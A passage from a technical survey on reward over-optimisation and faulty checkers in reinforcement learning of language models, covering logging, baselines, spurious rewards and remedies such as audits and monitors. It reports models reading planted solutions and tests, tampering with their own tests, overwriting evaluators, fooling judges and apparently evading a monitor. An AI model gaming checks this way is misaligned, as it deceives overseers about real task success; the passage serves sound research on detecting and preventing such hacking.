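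Results differ on whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm. In Rad and colleagues' runs, false positives were slightly worse at the same $J$. In the arithmetic task, false positives were slightly worse for Qwen, but OLMo lost twice as much accuracy to false negatives as to false positives.

It is also unclear how well anyone can predict the damage before training. Egashira and colleagues found that overall error rates don't predict it. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the kind of failure from selection error and optimism, but not its severity. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and used them to predict which problems would produce false rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80), though these rewards did little harm.

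This evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few policies exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The choice of model can change the result. In one experiment, six models were first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, were cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a Llama model of similar size hardly cheated. Gupta and Joshi found no study of checker errors in agent training, although Gray Swan's benchmark covers cheating by agents.

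## Telling real gains from over-optimisation during a run

The training reward can rise whether the policy is really improving or over-optimising the reward, so a trainer can't distinguish the two from the reward alone. The trainer also needs a second measure whose errors differ from the reward's, and baselines that show how much the policy would have improved without an informative reward. Error rates measured before training poorly predict how much damage over-optimisation will do, so the second measure and the baselines should be ready when training starts.

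### Before the first step

The second measure runs once per checkpoint rather than on every rollout, so it can be slower and more expensive than the reward. For the news summaries, readers could mark 200 summaries at each checkpoint as accurate or inaccurate. If about 70% are accurate, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a fall of two points could easily be sampling noise.

The trainer also needs separate sets of prompts for training, for comparing checkpoints, and for a single test at the end. Without the final test set, the chosen checkpoint will look better than it is, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours checkpoints that scored well by luck.

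The easiest baseline to run is the untrained model with a better prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Other useful baselines are supervised training on the same references and two short runs, one with a format-only reward and one with a random reward.

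### What to log

| Log at each checkpoint | Worrying pattern | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each part of the reward | The total rises while one part falls | An easy reward outweighs a hard one |
| Spread of rewards within groups | Falls towards zero | All rollouts earn the same, so little signal is left |
| KL from the starting model | Climbs while the second measure stands still | The policy is changing without improving |
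| Answer length, share of answers cut off | Drifts steadily | Padding, or skipped reasoning |
| Repeated phrases, commonest openings | Become more frequent | Loops or stock text |
| A few dozen outputs, read in full | Readers dislike what scores well | A fault that no counter covers |

The outputs chosen for reading should include the highest-scoring ones. If 2% of rollouts contain a trick, a random sample of 20 will miss it about two times in three, but if the trick raises the score, it will be common among the top-scoring rollouts.

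Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs, is also often logged, but it is a poor guide to whether gains are real. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell. On harder problems, entropy could also fall without any improvement in accuracy.

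A model's internal activations may give earlier warning of reward hacking than its output does. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes classifiers that use these activations to detect hacking while the model writes. It reports that signs of hacking often appeared in the activations before they showed in the final output, though it tested only one hacking benchmark.

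### Reading a log

The log below is invented. It describes a policy trained on ROUGE-L to summarise news items. Readers judge 200 summaries at each checkpoint.

| Step | ROUGE-L (proxy) | Spread within groups | KL | Words | Summaries with a repeated phrase | Accurate and readable (true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.060 | 0 | 24 | 1% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.055 | 4 | 23 | 1% | 68% |
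| 200 | 0.40 | 0.048 | 11 | 24 | 2% | 73% |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.035 | 24 | 29 | 7% | 66% |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.020 | 46 | 35 | 19% | 52% |

ROUGE-L rises at every checkpoint, but the true reward peaks at step 200. At step 300 the trainer can't yet be sure that it has peaked, because a fall from 73% to 66% is only about one and a half standard errors when each figure is based on 200 summaries. But the summaries have also become longer and more repetitive, which is consistent with the policy padding its text to match more words. By step 400 the fall is more than four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

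The KL column gives an earlier hint. ROUGE-L rose by 0.05 over the first 4 units of KL but by only 0.02 over the last 22, so the policy was moving further for less reward. Meanwhile, the spread within groups shrank to a third of its starting value, so GRPO was magnifying smaller and smaller differences.

The checkpoint from step 200 is the best candidate, and the trainer should test it once on the unused prompts. The summaries from step 300 are worth reading closely, since they probably show an early form of the fault.

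### Scoring each model on every metric

A speech experiment shows how much a model's apparent improvement can depend on the choice of metric. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter IBM model to answer open questions about audiobook recordings. They ran GRPO separately with each of five rewards: BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, and METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and gives extra weight to recall. They then scored every model on all five metrics and on BERTScore.

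| Trained on | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.74 | 51.26 | 53.01 | 91.17 |
| References (supervised) | 40.88 | 61.50 | 64.64 | 94.15 |
| BLEU | 44.90 | 64.88 | 68.48 | 94.45 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 65.44 | 59.27 | 93.56 |
| METEOR | 37.69 | 62.63 | 70.25 | 94.04 |

Each of the five rewards produced the best score on its own metric. The model trained on ROUGE-L scored 4 points higher than the supervised model on ROUGE-L, but 3 points lower on BLEU and 5 lower on METEOR, so the training would have looked successful if ROUGE-L had been the only metric checked.

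Elmakies and colleagues recommend BLEU because training on it gave the highest average over all six metrics. That average includes BLEU, so BERTScore, which none of the runs trained on, is a fairer comparison. The BLEU-trained model also comes first on BERTScore. It is the only one of the five to beat supervised training on that metric, but the margin is just 0.3 points, and no people rated the answers.

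Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar effect, which they call "reward overfitting". They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to translate software manuals while keeping the markup tags intact. Training on BLEU raised BLEU the most, but COMET, a learned metric also meant to measure translation quality, rose most when the reward was Node-chrF, which compares the text inside each tag with the reference.

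The effect is small, and the detailed results support it only partly. Across the four translation directions with full markup, training on BLEU raised BLEU by an average of 0.7 points and left COMET unchanged, but training on Node-chrF gave slightly better scores on both. On a simplified version of the documents, training on BLEU raised both metrics. The speech experiment is stronger evidence.

The human evaluation in the translation study can't show what reinforcement learning added, because it left out the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started. Instead, one annotator compared the final model with the original model, which had example translations in its prompt. Across 60 pages, the annotator preferred the final model's version on 29, the original model's on 13, and neither on 18.

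### Graders that fail together

Suppose the reward and the second grader each accept 10% of bad answers. If their errors are unrelated, the second grader will catch nine in ten of the bad answers that the reward accepts, leaving only 1% of all bad answers accepted by both. But if they make the same errors, both may accept the same 10%, and the second grader will catch none of these answers as training makes them more common.

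Metrics in the same family miss the same kinds of error because they are designed alike, which is why ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L both gave the false sentence about the clinic the higher score. Learned metrics often share training data and architecture, which may be why MetricX and xCOMET both scored the Korean translation too highly.

Adding more model judges helps less than it would if their votes were independent. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes. In another study, policies trained against judges that reason before deciding also learned to fool the separate "gold" judge, and one reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

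Two judges can also share a mistake in their instructions. In a third study from the same survey, a strong judge applied a list of grading criteria reliably throughout training, but judges without the list preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The criteria were flawed, so a more accurate judge would not have helped.

A second grader is therefore most useful when it uses different information from the first. It could run the code on new inputs, check whether the summary answers a factual question it should cover, or be a human reader. Another test that takes little effort is to reword the answers and score them again. When researchers did this with answers from a policy trained against a model that scores reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that a large part of the gain had come from phrasing.

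### Random rewards as a baseline

Even a trustworthy benchmark can mislead if almost any training would have raised the score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, with different kinds of reward. Accuracy rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for matching a known wrong answer, and 21.4 points with rewards assigned by coin toss.

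Llama and OLMo models mostly did not benefit from these spurious rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the Qwen model's accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

A simple word count showed part of what had changed. Before training, 65% of the Qwen model's answers contained Python code, which it wrote out but could not run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, over two thirds of the gain from training on random rewards.

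Researchers have offered three main explanations for the rest of the puzzle, the first of which is clipping. Coin-toss rewards give every answer an average advantage of zero, so unclipped updates should cancel out over time. But clipping favours tokens that are already likely, which could reinforce the model's existing behaviour. Shao and colleagues adopted this explanation in their 2026 revision. In their main comparison, runs without clipping did not reproduce the gain within 650 steps, although some other unclipped runs improved by chance.

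Chen and colleagues found nearly the reverse with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping, and clipping could lower accuracy. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens, too few by their calculation to provide a useful signal. Xin and colleagues still saw gains from their format-and-length reward without clipping, but that reward carries information, so their result doesn't settle what happens with random rewards.

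The second explanation is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and a Llama model did so in 3.8%. Neither model could do this for any problem in LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards improved it steadily.

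Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat template, the standard text wrapped around each prompt, lowered the untrained Qwen model's score considerably. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. As training on incorrect rewards continued, the model assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. They could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the activity of certain neurons. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that better formatting explains this small gain.

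The third explanation is the strength of the model. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the unclipped run became unstable. A weaker Qwen model did not improve as much. They calculate how much advantage random rewards take away from correct answers, on average, when $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct:

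$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or 2 are. A strong model therefore loses less than one that gets half right, but so does a model that gets only 2 right. In every case, the loss equals the whole advantage that a perfect checker would have given to the correct answers. The formula explains why strong models lose little, but not why they improve. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, since the paper describes both the model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

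The latest experiment suggests that each of these explanations is incomplete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated school mathematics problems and two checkpoints of an OLMo model. One checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from shortly after the developers switched to more selective, task-focused data. They trained both on the same saved rollouts and random rewards, with 16 runs per combination.

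| Rollouts written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The model improves on new problems, which memorised test problems can't fully explain. The later checkpoint also gains more from the same rollouts, so the quality of the rollouts can't account for the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out an ability that the model has but rarely uses. They also tried replacing the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems still reached 68.5% in the best run when the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, but never rose above 23% when the whole prompt was random.

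The table also shows that a single run can mislead. The later checkpoint reached 80% in its best run on the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, but its average gain on those rollouts was only 4.5 points. Such large variation may explain why two groups could disagree about clipping on the same model.

Gupta and Joshi still treated the mechanism as an open question in October 2026. Contamination seems the best explanation for the size of the Qwen gains on MATH-500, but it can't account for the OLMo results. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and using spurious rewards as a control. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than the control did. The advantage over the control was clearer in BLEUBERI, where random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's average by 1 point and BLEU raised it by 10.

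### Planting hacks to count them

It can be hard to tell whether a policy that scores well has cheated. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting opportunities to cheat. They added a simulated file system to text-based games and hid the solution, a bug in the game's code, or the opponent's instructions there. A program records every use of a planted hack, so nobody has to interpret the model's behaviour.

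One study tested 12 models on 21 games. On average, the models hacked in 17.2% of three-game series, but the rate depended heavily on the type of hack. For example, GPT-5.4 mini never opened the hidden solution but exploited the planted bug 40% of the time. In separate experiments, harder games led to more hacking, and a model that had hacked once nearly always did so again.

The benchmark also reports how often each model wins without hacking, which could help a trainer see whether skill is rising along with the score. But this figure probably overstates the skill of models that hack often, because it leaves out the games in which they hacked, which tend to be the hard ones.

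Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. Each task has a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, with a note not to explore it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks without a warning, in 15.9% after a general warning against unintended solutions, and never when told not to read that folder. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 47.7%, 59.8% and 16.3%.

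These rates are a lower bound, since a model that cheats without touching the folder counts as honest. A model may also disclose a hack that is recorded against it. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests and then told the user it had. A low rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Among four models, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on these tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description.

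Both papers evaluate finished models. A trainer could test every checkpoint on the same kind of planted task, kept out of the training prompts, and plot the hack rate alongside the reward.

### What to report afterwards

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because most studies describe their checker too briefly for others to reproduce its errors. Under the protocol, researchers report the checker's version and settings and, separately, the grader used in evaluation. They also measure the checker's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A checker's accuracy can change a great deal between those two points. In one study that did not involve training, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

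The protocol also includes plotting a trusted reward beside the training reward, reporting results from the final checkpoint as well as the best one, and running several random seeds. Reports should give single-attempt accuracy alongside pass@k, the share of problems the policy solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Averages can hide losses on individual problems. In one study of models trained on their own majority answers, single-attempt accuracy held steady or rose even though 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% were newly learned.

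Gupta and Joshi recommend evaluating more than one model family, including baselines with random and format-only rewards, using benchmarks newer than the model, testing for contamination, and reporting results by problem. They also recommend checking the answer keys and releasing the checker's verdicts. Their protocol sets no thresholds, so whoever trains the model must still decide how large a gap between the training reward and the trusted reward to accept.

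## Limiting over-optimisation

A trainer can limit how far training changes the policy, change the reward, correct the checker, or use a better check on some of the rollouts. Only some of these remedies add information about which answers are good, and whether a remedy does so matters more than how strongly it acts.

### Holding the policy back

The KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reward. If training reached the exact optimum of this objective, each answer's probability would be

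$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Answers with equal rewards have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as a baseline. Suppose a model starts with 30% correct answers, 10% wrong answers that the checker accepts, and 60% rejected answers. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum has 62% correct answers and 21% accepted errors. As $\beta$ approaches 0, these figures approach 75% and 25%. One in four accepted answers is wrong at every penalty strength, so a stronger penalty reduces accepted errors only by reducing correct answers too.

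This helps explain why developers can set the penalty to zero in many RLVR recipes, where they trust a rule-based checker or want the policy to move far from the starting model. If the checker accepts few wrong answers, the penalty has little over-optimisation to prevent.

The case for a penalty is stronger with graded metrics. ROUGE-L gave the false sentence about the clinic 0.875 and the true one 0.57. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the false sentence against the true one by about 1.8 if $\beta=0.5$, and by about 21 if $\beta=0.1$. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effective $\beta$, so these figures hold only for unnormalised rewards.)

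Actual training departs from the formula because all prompts share the same weights. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny transformer, without a KL penalty, on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, this share fell to 2.5%, because the checker rejected that answer on the other 63 problems, which pushed its probability down. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% after training, though the ten runs varied widely. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose by 60 percentage points.

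A KL penalty limits how much the share of accepted errors can change, but the guarantee is weak at commonly used strengths. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, derives a bound for exact gradient training that starts from the reference model. If the checker initially accepts a share $p_0$ of answers and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the KL divergence never exceeds $(1-p_0)/\beta$, and the probability of an accepted error changes by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With $p_0=0.7$, guaranteeing that this probability rises by no more than 10 percentage points requires a $\beta$ of 15. Published recipes that keep the penalty use values such as 0.001 or 0.04. At 0.04 the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, although the penalty may still help.

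The direct tests mostly use reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varies $\beta$ for a 1-billion-parameter summariser and finds that larger values keep the policy close to its starting point but reduce exploration. A method that holds back only the updates for which the reward model is unreliable reached a higher peak in true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a KL penalty works fairly well and that periodically resetting the reference model sometimes works better. Its own method steers training away from policies whose reward changes steeply with small changes in the weights. This method did best overall, though resets were slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

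Stopping early also limits how far the policy moves. If true quality depended only on distance from the starting model, as in Gao and colleagues' formula, a penalty that held the policy at a KL of 20 would do no better than stopping training when the KL reached 20. Early stopping needs no reference model and no $\beta$ chosen in advance, but it does need a second measure for choosing the checkpoint.

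Early stopping can't help if training does harm from the start. Moya and colleagues show this with a small simulated policy that chooses among fixed answers. When wrong answers initially made up 10% of those accepted, correctness rose with the reward throughout training. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning, so the best checkpoint was the untrained policy.

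A safe number of training steps is also hard to choose in advance. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that began to exploit biases planted in a judge after 68 to 478 steps. In another study, a policy's first attempts to overwrite its evaluator failed and became rarer, but later attempts succeeded.

### Changing the reward

Capping the reward removes the incentive to raise a score beyond a chosen level. Suppose four summaries have ROUGE scores of 0.30, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.60, and the trainer caps the reward at 0.40. The last three then tie, with advantages of +0.58 each, and the first gets −1.73. Once all the rollouts for a prompt exceed the cap, the prompt gives no further signal, so the cap works like early stopping for each prompt. A cap of 0.5 would also make the two clinic sentences tie, so the reward would no longer favour the false one, though it would not favour the true one either.

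A saturating reward, which flattens gradually at high scores, works less well with GRPO. If the curve shrinks the gaps between four high scores to a hundredth of their size, GRPO restores them when it divides by the standard deviation. To prevent this, the trainer would have to drop that division or make the curve completely flat. A cap that is too low also stops useful learning. Gupta and Joshi list ten families of remedies, which include neither caps nor early stopping, so the argument for caps depends mainly on this arithmetic.

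A second signal can cover what the first one misses, as the reward model did in IF-RLVR and the word alignment did in WALAR. But the policy can exploit the second signal too. *VeriGate* (2026) limits this risk by using a model that scores reasoning steps, but only when the answer checker gives no learning signal. When such a model supplied the whole reward, its score rose quickly while the share of correct answers hardly changed. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. With the restriction, the model's score and the share of correct answers rose together. The method does not address errors in the answer checker.

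### Updating the reward against the current policy

A learned reward can also become outdated as the policy changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this in *RIVAL* while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. They trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those the Qwen model produced before this training, and it did so with 99.5% accuracy. During GRPO the reward kept rising, but the policy began to translate sentences that were not in the source. By GPT-4o's ratings, the policy first closed some of the gap to GPT-4o's translations and then fell further behind.

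Their remedy alternates two steps. The policy trains against the reward model, and the reward model then trains to tell GPT-4o's translations from the policy's latest ones. It also sees some translations from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget old faults. GPT-4o and COMETKiwi then scored the results on subtitles:

| Training | GPT-4o | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Supervised | 3.46 | 65.89 |
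| GRPO, original reward model | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| GRPO, reward model retrained once | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| GRPO, reward model retrained twice | 3.53 | 66.49 |

After one retraining, the policy outperformed supervised training. After the second, GPT-4o rated its translations lower, while their COMETKiwi score rose slightly. GPT-4o is also a weak judge here because the reward model trained the policy to produce translations like GPT-4o's own.

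Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that the preference signal alone left the policy too free to drift. For a standard translation benchmark, they therefore trained the reward model to predict BLEU scores as well. After two retrainings, the policy's BLEU score for English-to-Chinese translation was 39.4 with this addition and 30.1 without it. Its score on COMETKiwi, which was not part of the reward, was 72.6 with the addition and 71.9 without it.

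The method takes a lot of compute, because each round retrains a reward model ten times the size of the policy. It also didn't fully prevent translation from getting worse in other languages. On English-to-German translation, which was not in the training data, the COMETKiwi score fell from 71.5 to 68.7, though supervised training lowered it further, to 67.9.

### Repairing the checker

If the checker has a known fault, the trainer can fix it directly, as Helff and colleagues did by renaming the trains in their logic puzzles. Li, Pandey and Chen found that repairs removing the same number of errors led to differences of up to 38 points in the policy's true accuracy, so the number of errors removed is a poor guide to a repair's value. They recommend first repairing the checker on wrong answers that it accepts and the model already gives to many different prompts.

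Repairing tests can introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. In the same study, a procedure that ran the code to check each repair fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another study, hardening the graders for tool-using agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success, but the study tested finished models rather than the effect on training.

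When a rule mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, a second checker can re-examine the rejections. TinyV uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model for this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points with their small model, but training took 25.7% longer. Neither method removes the rule's false positives, and TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported.

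Training a model-based judge on known tricks helps for a while. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this training prevented all eight collapses caused by meaningless strings that the judge accepted. However, a new search found strings that still fooled judges trained this way between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and the trainer knows their rates, it can correct the training signal without changing the checker. For a false-positive rate $\rho_+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho_-$, the corrected reward is

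$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

Rewards from an imperfect checker can be corrected by subtracting the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, then dividing by 1 minus the sum of its two error rates. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The denominator is the quantity $J$ from the theory of random errors, and when it is small, the division magnifies noise. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the whole correction, so the published methods apply the correction after normalising.

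A second version needs only the false-negative rate, which the trainer can estimate during the run by sending about 10% of the answers the rule rejects to a small model. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real rule-based checkers.

The correction failed in a study where the wrong entries in the answer key were the model's own typical mistakes, even when the method had the true error rates. On a question with such an entry, the checker always accepts that mistake and rejects the right answer. An average error rate doesn't show which questions are affected, and in that study only rechecking the answer key helped. Neither version of the correction has been tested on errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

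### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin explain when a rising reward hides falling correctness. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. With dots for rates of change, correctness falls exactly when

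$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more answers. For example, if the share of answers accepted ($p$) rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while the share of accepted answers that are wrong ($q$) rises from 0.30 to 0.42, the reward improves but correct answers fall from 49% to 46%.

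The average reward equals $p$, so it contains no information about $q$. Moya and colleagues prove that the rest of the training record doesn't help in general either. Suppose the policy writes two kinds of summary, A and B, and the checker accepts both, but only one is accurate. The checker's verdicts are the same whether that is A or B, so the run samples the same summaries and makes the same updates. A monitor that uses only this record must reach the same conclusion about A in both cases and be wrong in one of them, even if the record includes probabilities, gradients or more rollouts.

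The same argument limits any method that tries to reduce errors using only the record, including KL penalties and gradient regularisation. If such a method makes B rarer, it removes errors in one case and good summaries in the other. It can still work on a particular task, but it can't guarantee fewer errors and no loss of correct answers in both cases.

This is a worst-case result. A person who reads the rollouts can still spot a list of keywords, because knowing what the task requires rules out one of the two cases.

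### Using audits to correct the update

An audit checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Let $g$ be the gradient of the probability that an answer is accepted, and $h$ the gradient of the probability that it is accepted but wrong. The trainer estimates $h$ from the errors found in audits. If it audits a random quarter of accepted answers, each error it finds counts four times in the estimate.

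The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of $h$ from the update. But correct answers and accepted errors often share features, so this can suppress both. Moya and colleagues therefore first remove the part of $h$ that points along $g$:

$$v=h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g,\qquad \dot\theta=g-\lambda v$$

Since $v$ is perpendicular to $g$, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Any probability it removes from accepted errors must therefore go to correct answers. Accepted errors become rarer if $\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2>g\cdot h$, that is, if the correction reduces them faster than the reward increases them.

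If this strength lasts throughout training, there is also a limit on the share of errors:

$$q(t)\le b+\big(q(0)-b\big)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t},\qquad b=\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the correction's effectiveness and $D$ is an upper bound on the reward's pressure towards errors. The limit moves from the initial share towards $b$, which is small when the pressure is weak or the correction is strong. The proof assumes that the audits are accurate and cover every error the policy makes, and that the checker has no false negatives.

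To test the method, Moya and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. The checker tested only the last two of the twelve output digits. Every prompt included a hint in which only those two were right, so copying the hint earned full reward. Supervised training had already taught the model both to solve the task and to copy the hint. Each run then used 320 rollouts over 20 rounds. The table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

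| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after supervised stage | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, subtracting $h$ | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO, subtracting $v$ | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, subtracting $h$ | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO, subtracting $v$ | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for all of them, and reduced accuracy only slightly. Removing the overlap with $g$ sped up learning, with correctness at 85.0% after five rounds against 65.6% for the simpler correction, but made no lasting difference. The task is very favourable to audits, because the policy had one obvious trick and could already solve the problem properly.

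### Spending a limited number of audits

In more realistic tasks, designers must decide which answers to audit and what reward to give an answer when the audit catches an error. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied both questions with two programming tasks in which the policy could tamper with its own tests. Training started from policies that already cheated in about a quarter of rollouts and continued for 40 more steps.

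On the first task, a program that passes earns 3.5 and a well-formed failure earns 0.5. Suppose one of four rollouts cheats to pass and the other three are honest, well-formed failures. Without an audit, the cheating rollout gets an advantage of +1.73. If the trainer lowers the cheating rollout's reward to 0.5, all four rewards are equal and the group gives no training signal against cheating. If the trainer lowers it to −2.5, as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, the advantage becomes −1.73.

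Audits are most useful in groups with few passing rollouts, because GRPO reinforces a rare success most strongly. In a group of 16, a lone passing rollout has an advantage of 3.87, while each of 15 passing rollouts has 0.26. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passes first. With the −2.5 reward and a budget of a third of all passing rollouts, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training and used about twice as many audits.

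On the second task, they also tried giving each caught cheat extra weight to make up for those that random audits missed. This reduced cheating, but final accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than when they audited the low-pass groups first. The weighting matches a full audit on average only if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it makes individual updates much noisier. Auditing everything brought accuracy to within about two points of their method, which needed 28% as many audits. All these results depend on the stronger check being reliable.

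### Penalising or filtering flagged rollouts

A monitor that needs fewer resources can replace the audit, but it makes more mistakes. In a benchmark on the first of these programming tasks, researchers trained Qwen3-4B from the start, with three runs per setting. Without intervention, the model learned to cheat in every run and did so in about 79% of test answers. The researchers then either penalised the rollouts a monitor flagged or removed them from the update.

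With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and filtering kept it at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that coded better than those trained in an environment without the loophole. With less accurate monitors, penalties suppressed cheating more reliably but reduced coding ability more. Across the imperfect monitors, cheating rose above 20% in one run with penalties and four with filtering. Filtering removes detected cheats from the update without discouraging related behaviour, such as writing a test function alongside a correct program. It also shrinks the batch, so each undetected cheat has more influence on the update.

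The one failure with penalties happened because the penalty was too small. It only cancelled the 3 points for correctness, so a response caught cheating still earned 0.5 for format. If the monitor misses one cheat in ten, cheating earns $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$ on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Lowering the reward for a caught cheat to −2.5, as Li, Wang and colleagues did, would reduce the average to −1.9.

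A more accurate monitor did not always prevent more cheating. A classifier that read the model's internal activations was right about 80% of the time, and with penalties it prevented cheating in all three runs. An otherwise perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts flipped at random was right 90% of the time but allowed an average cheating rate of 15%. In runs where cheating took hold, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one of them, the policy wrote much longer answers, which the language model serving as monitor judged less accurately. This suggests that the policy may have learned to evade the monitor, but there were too few runs to be sure.

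### Which errors each remedy has faced

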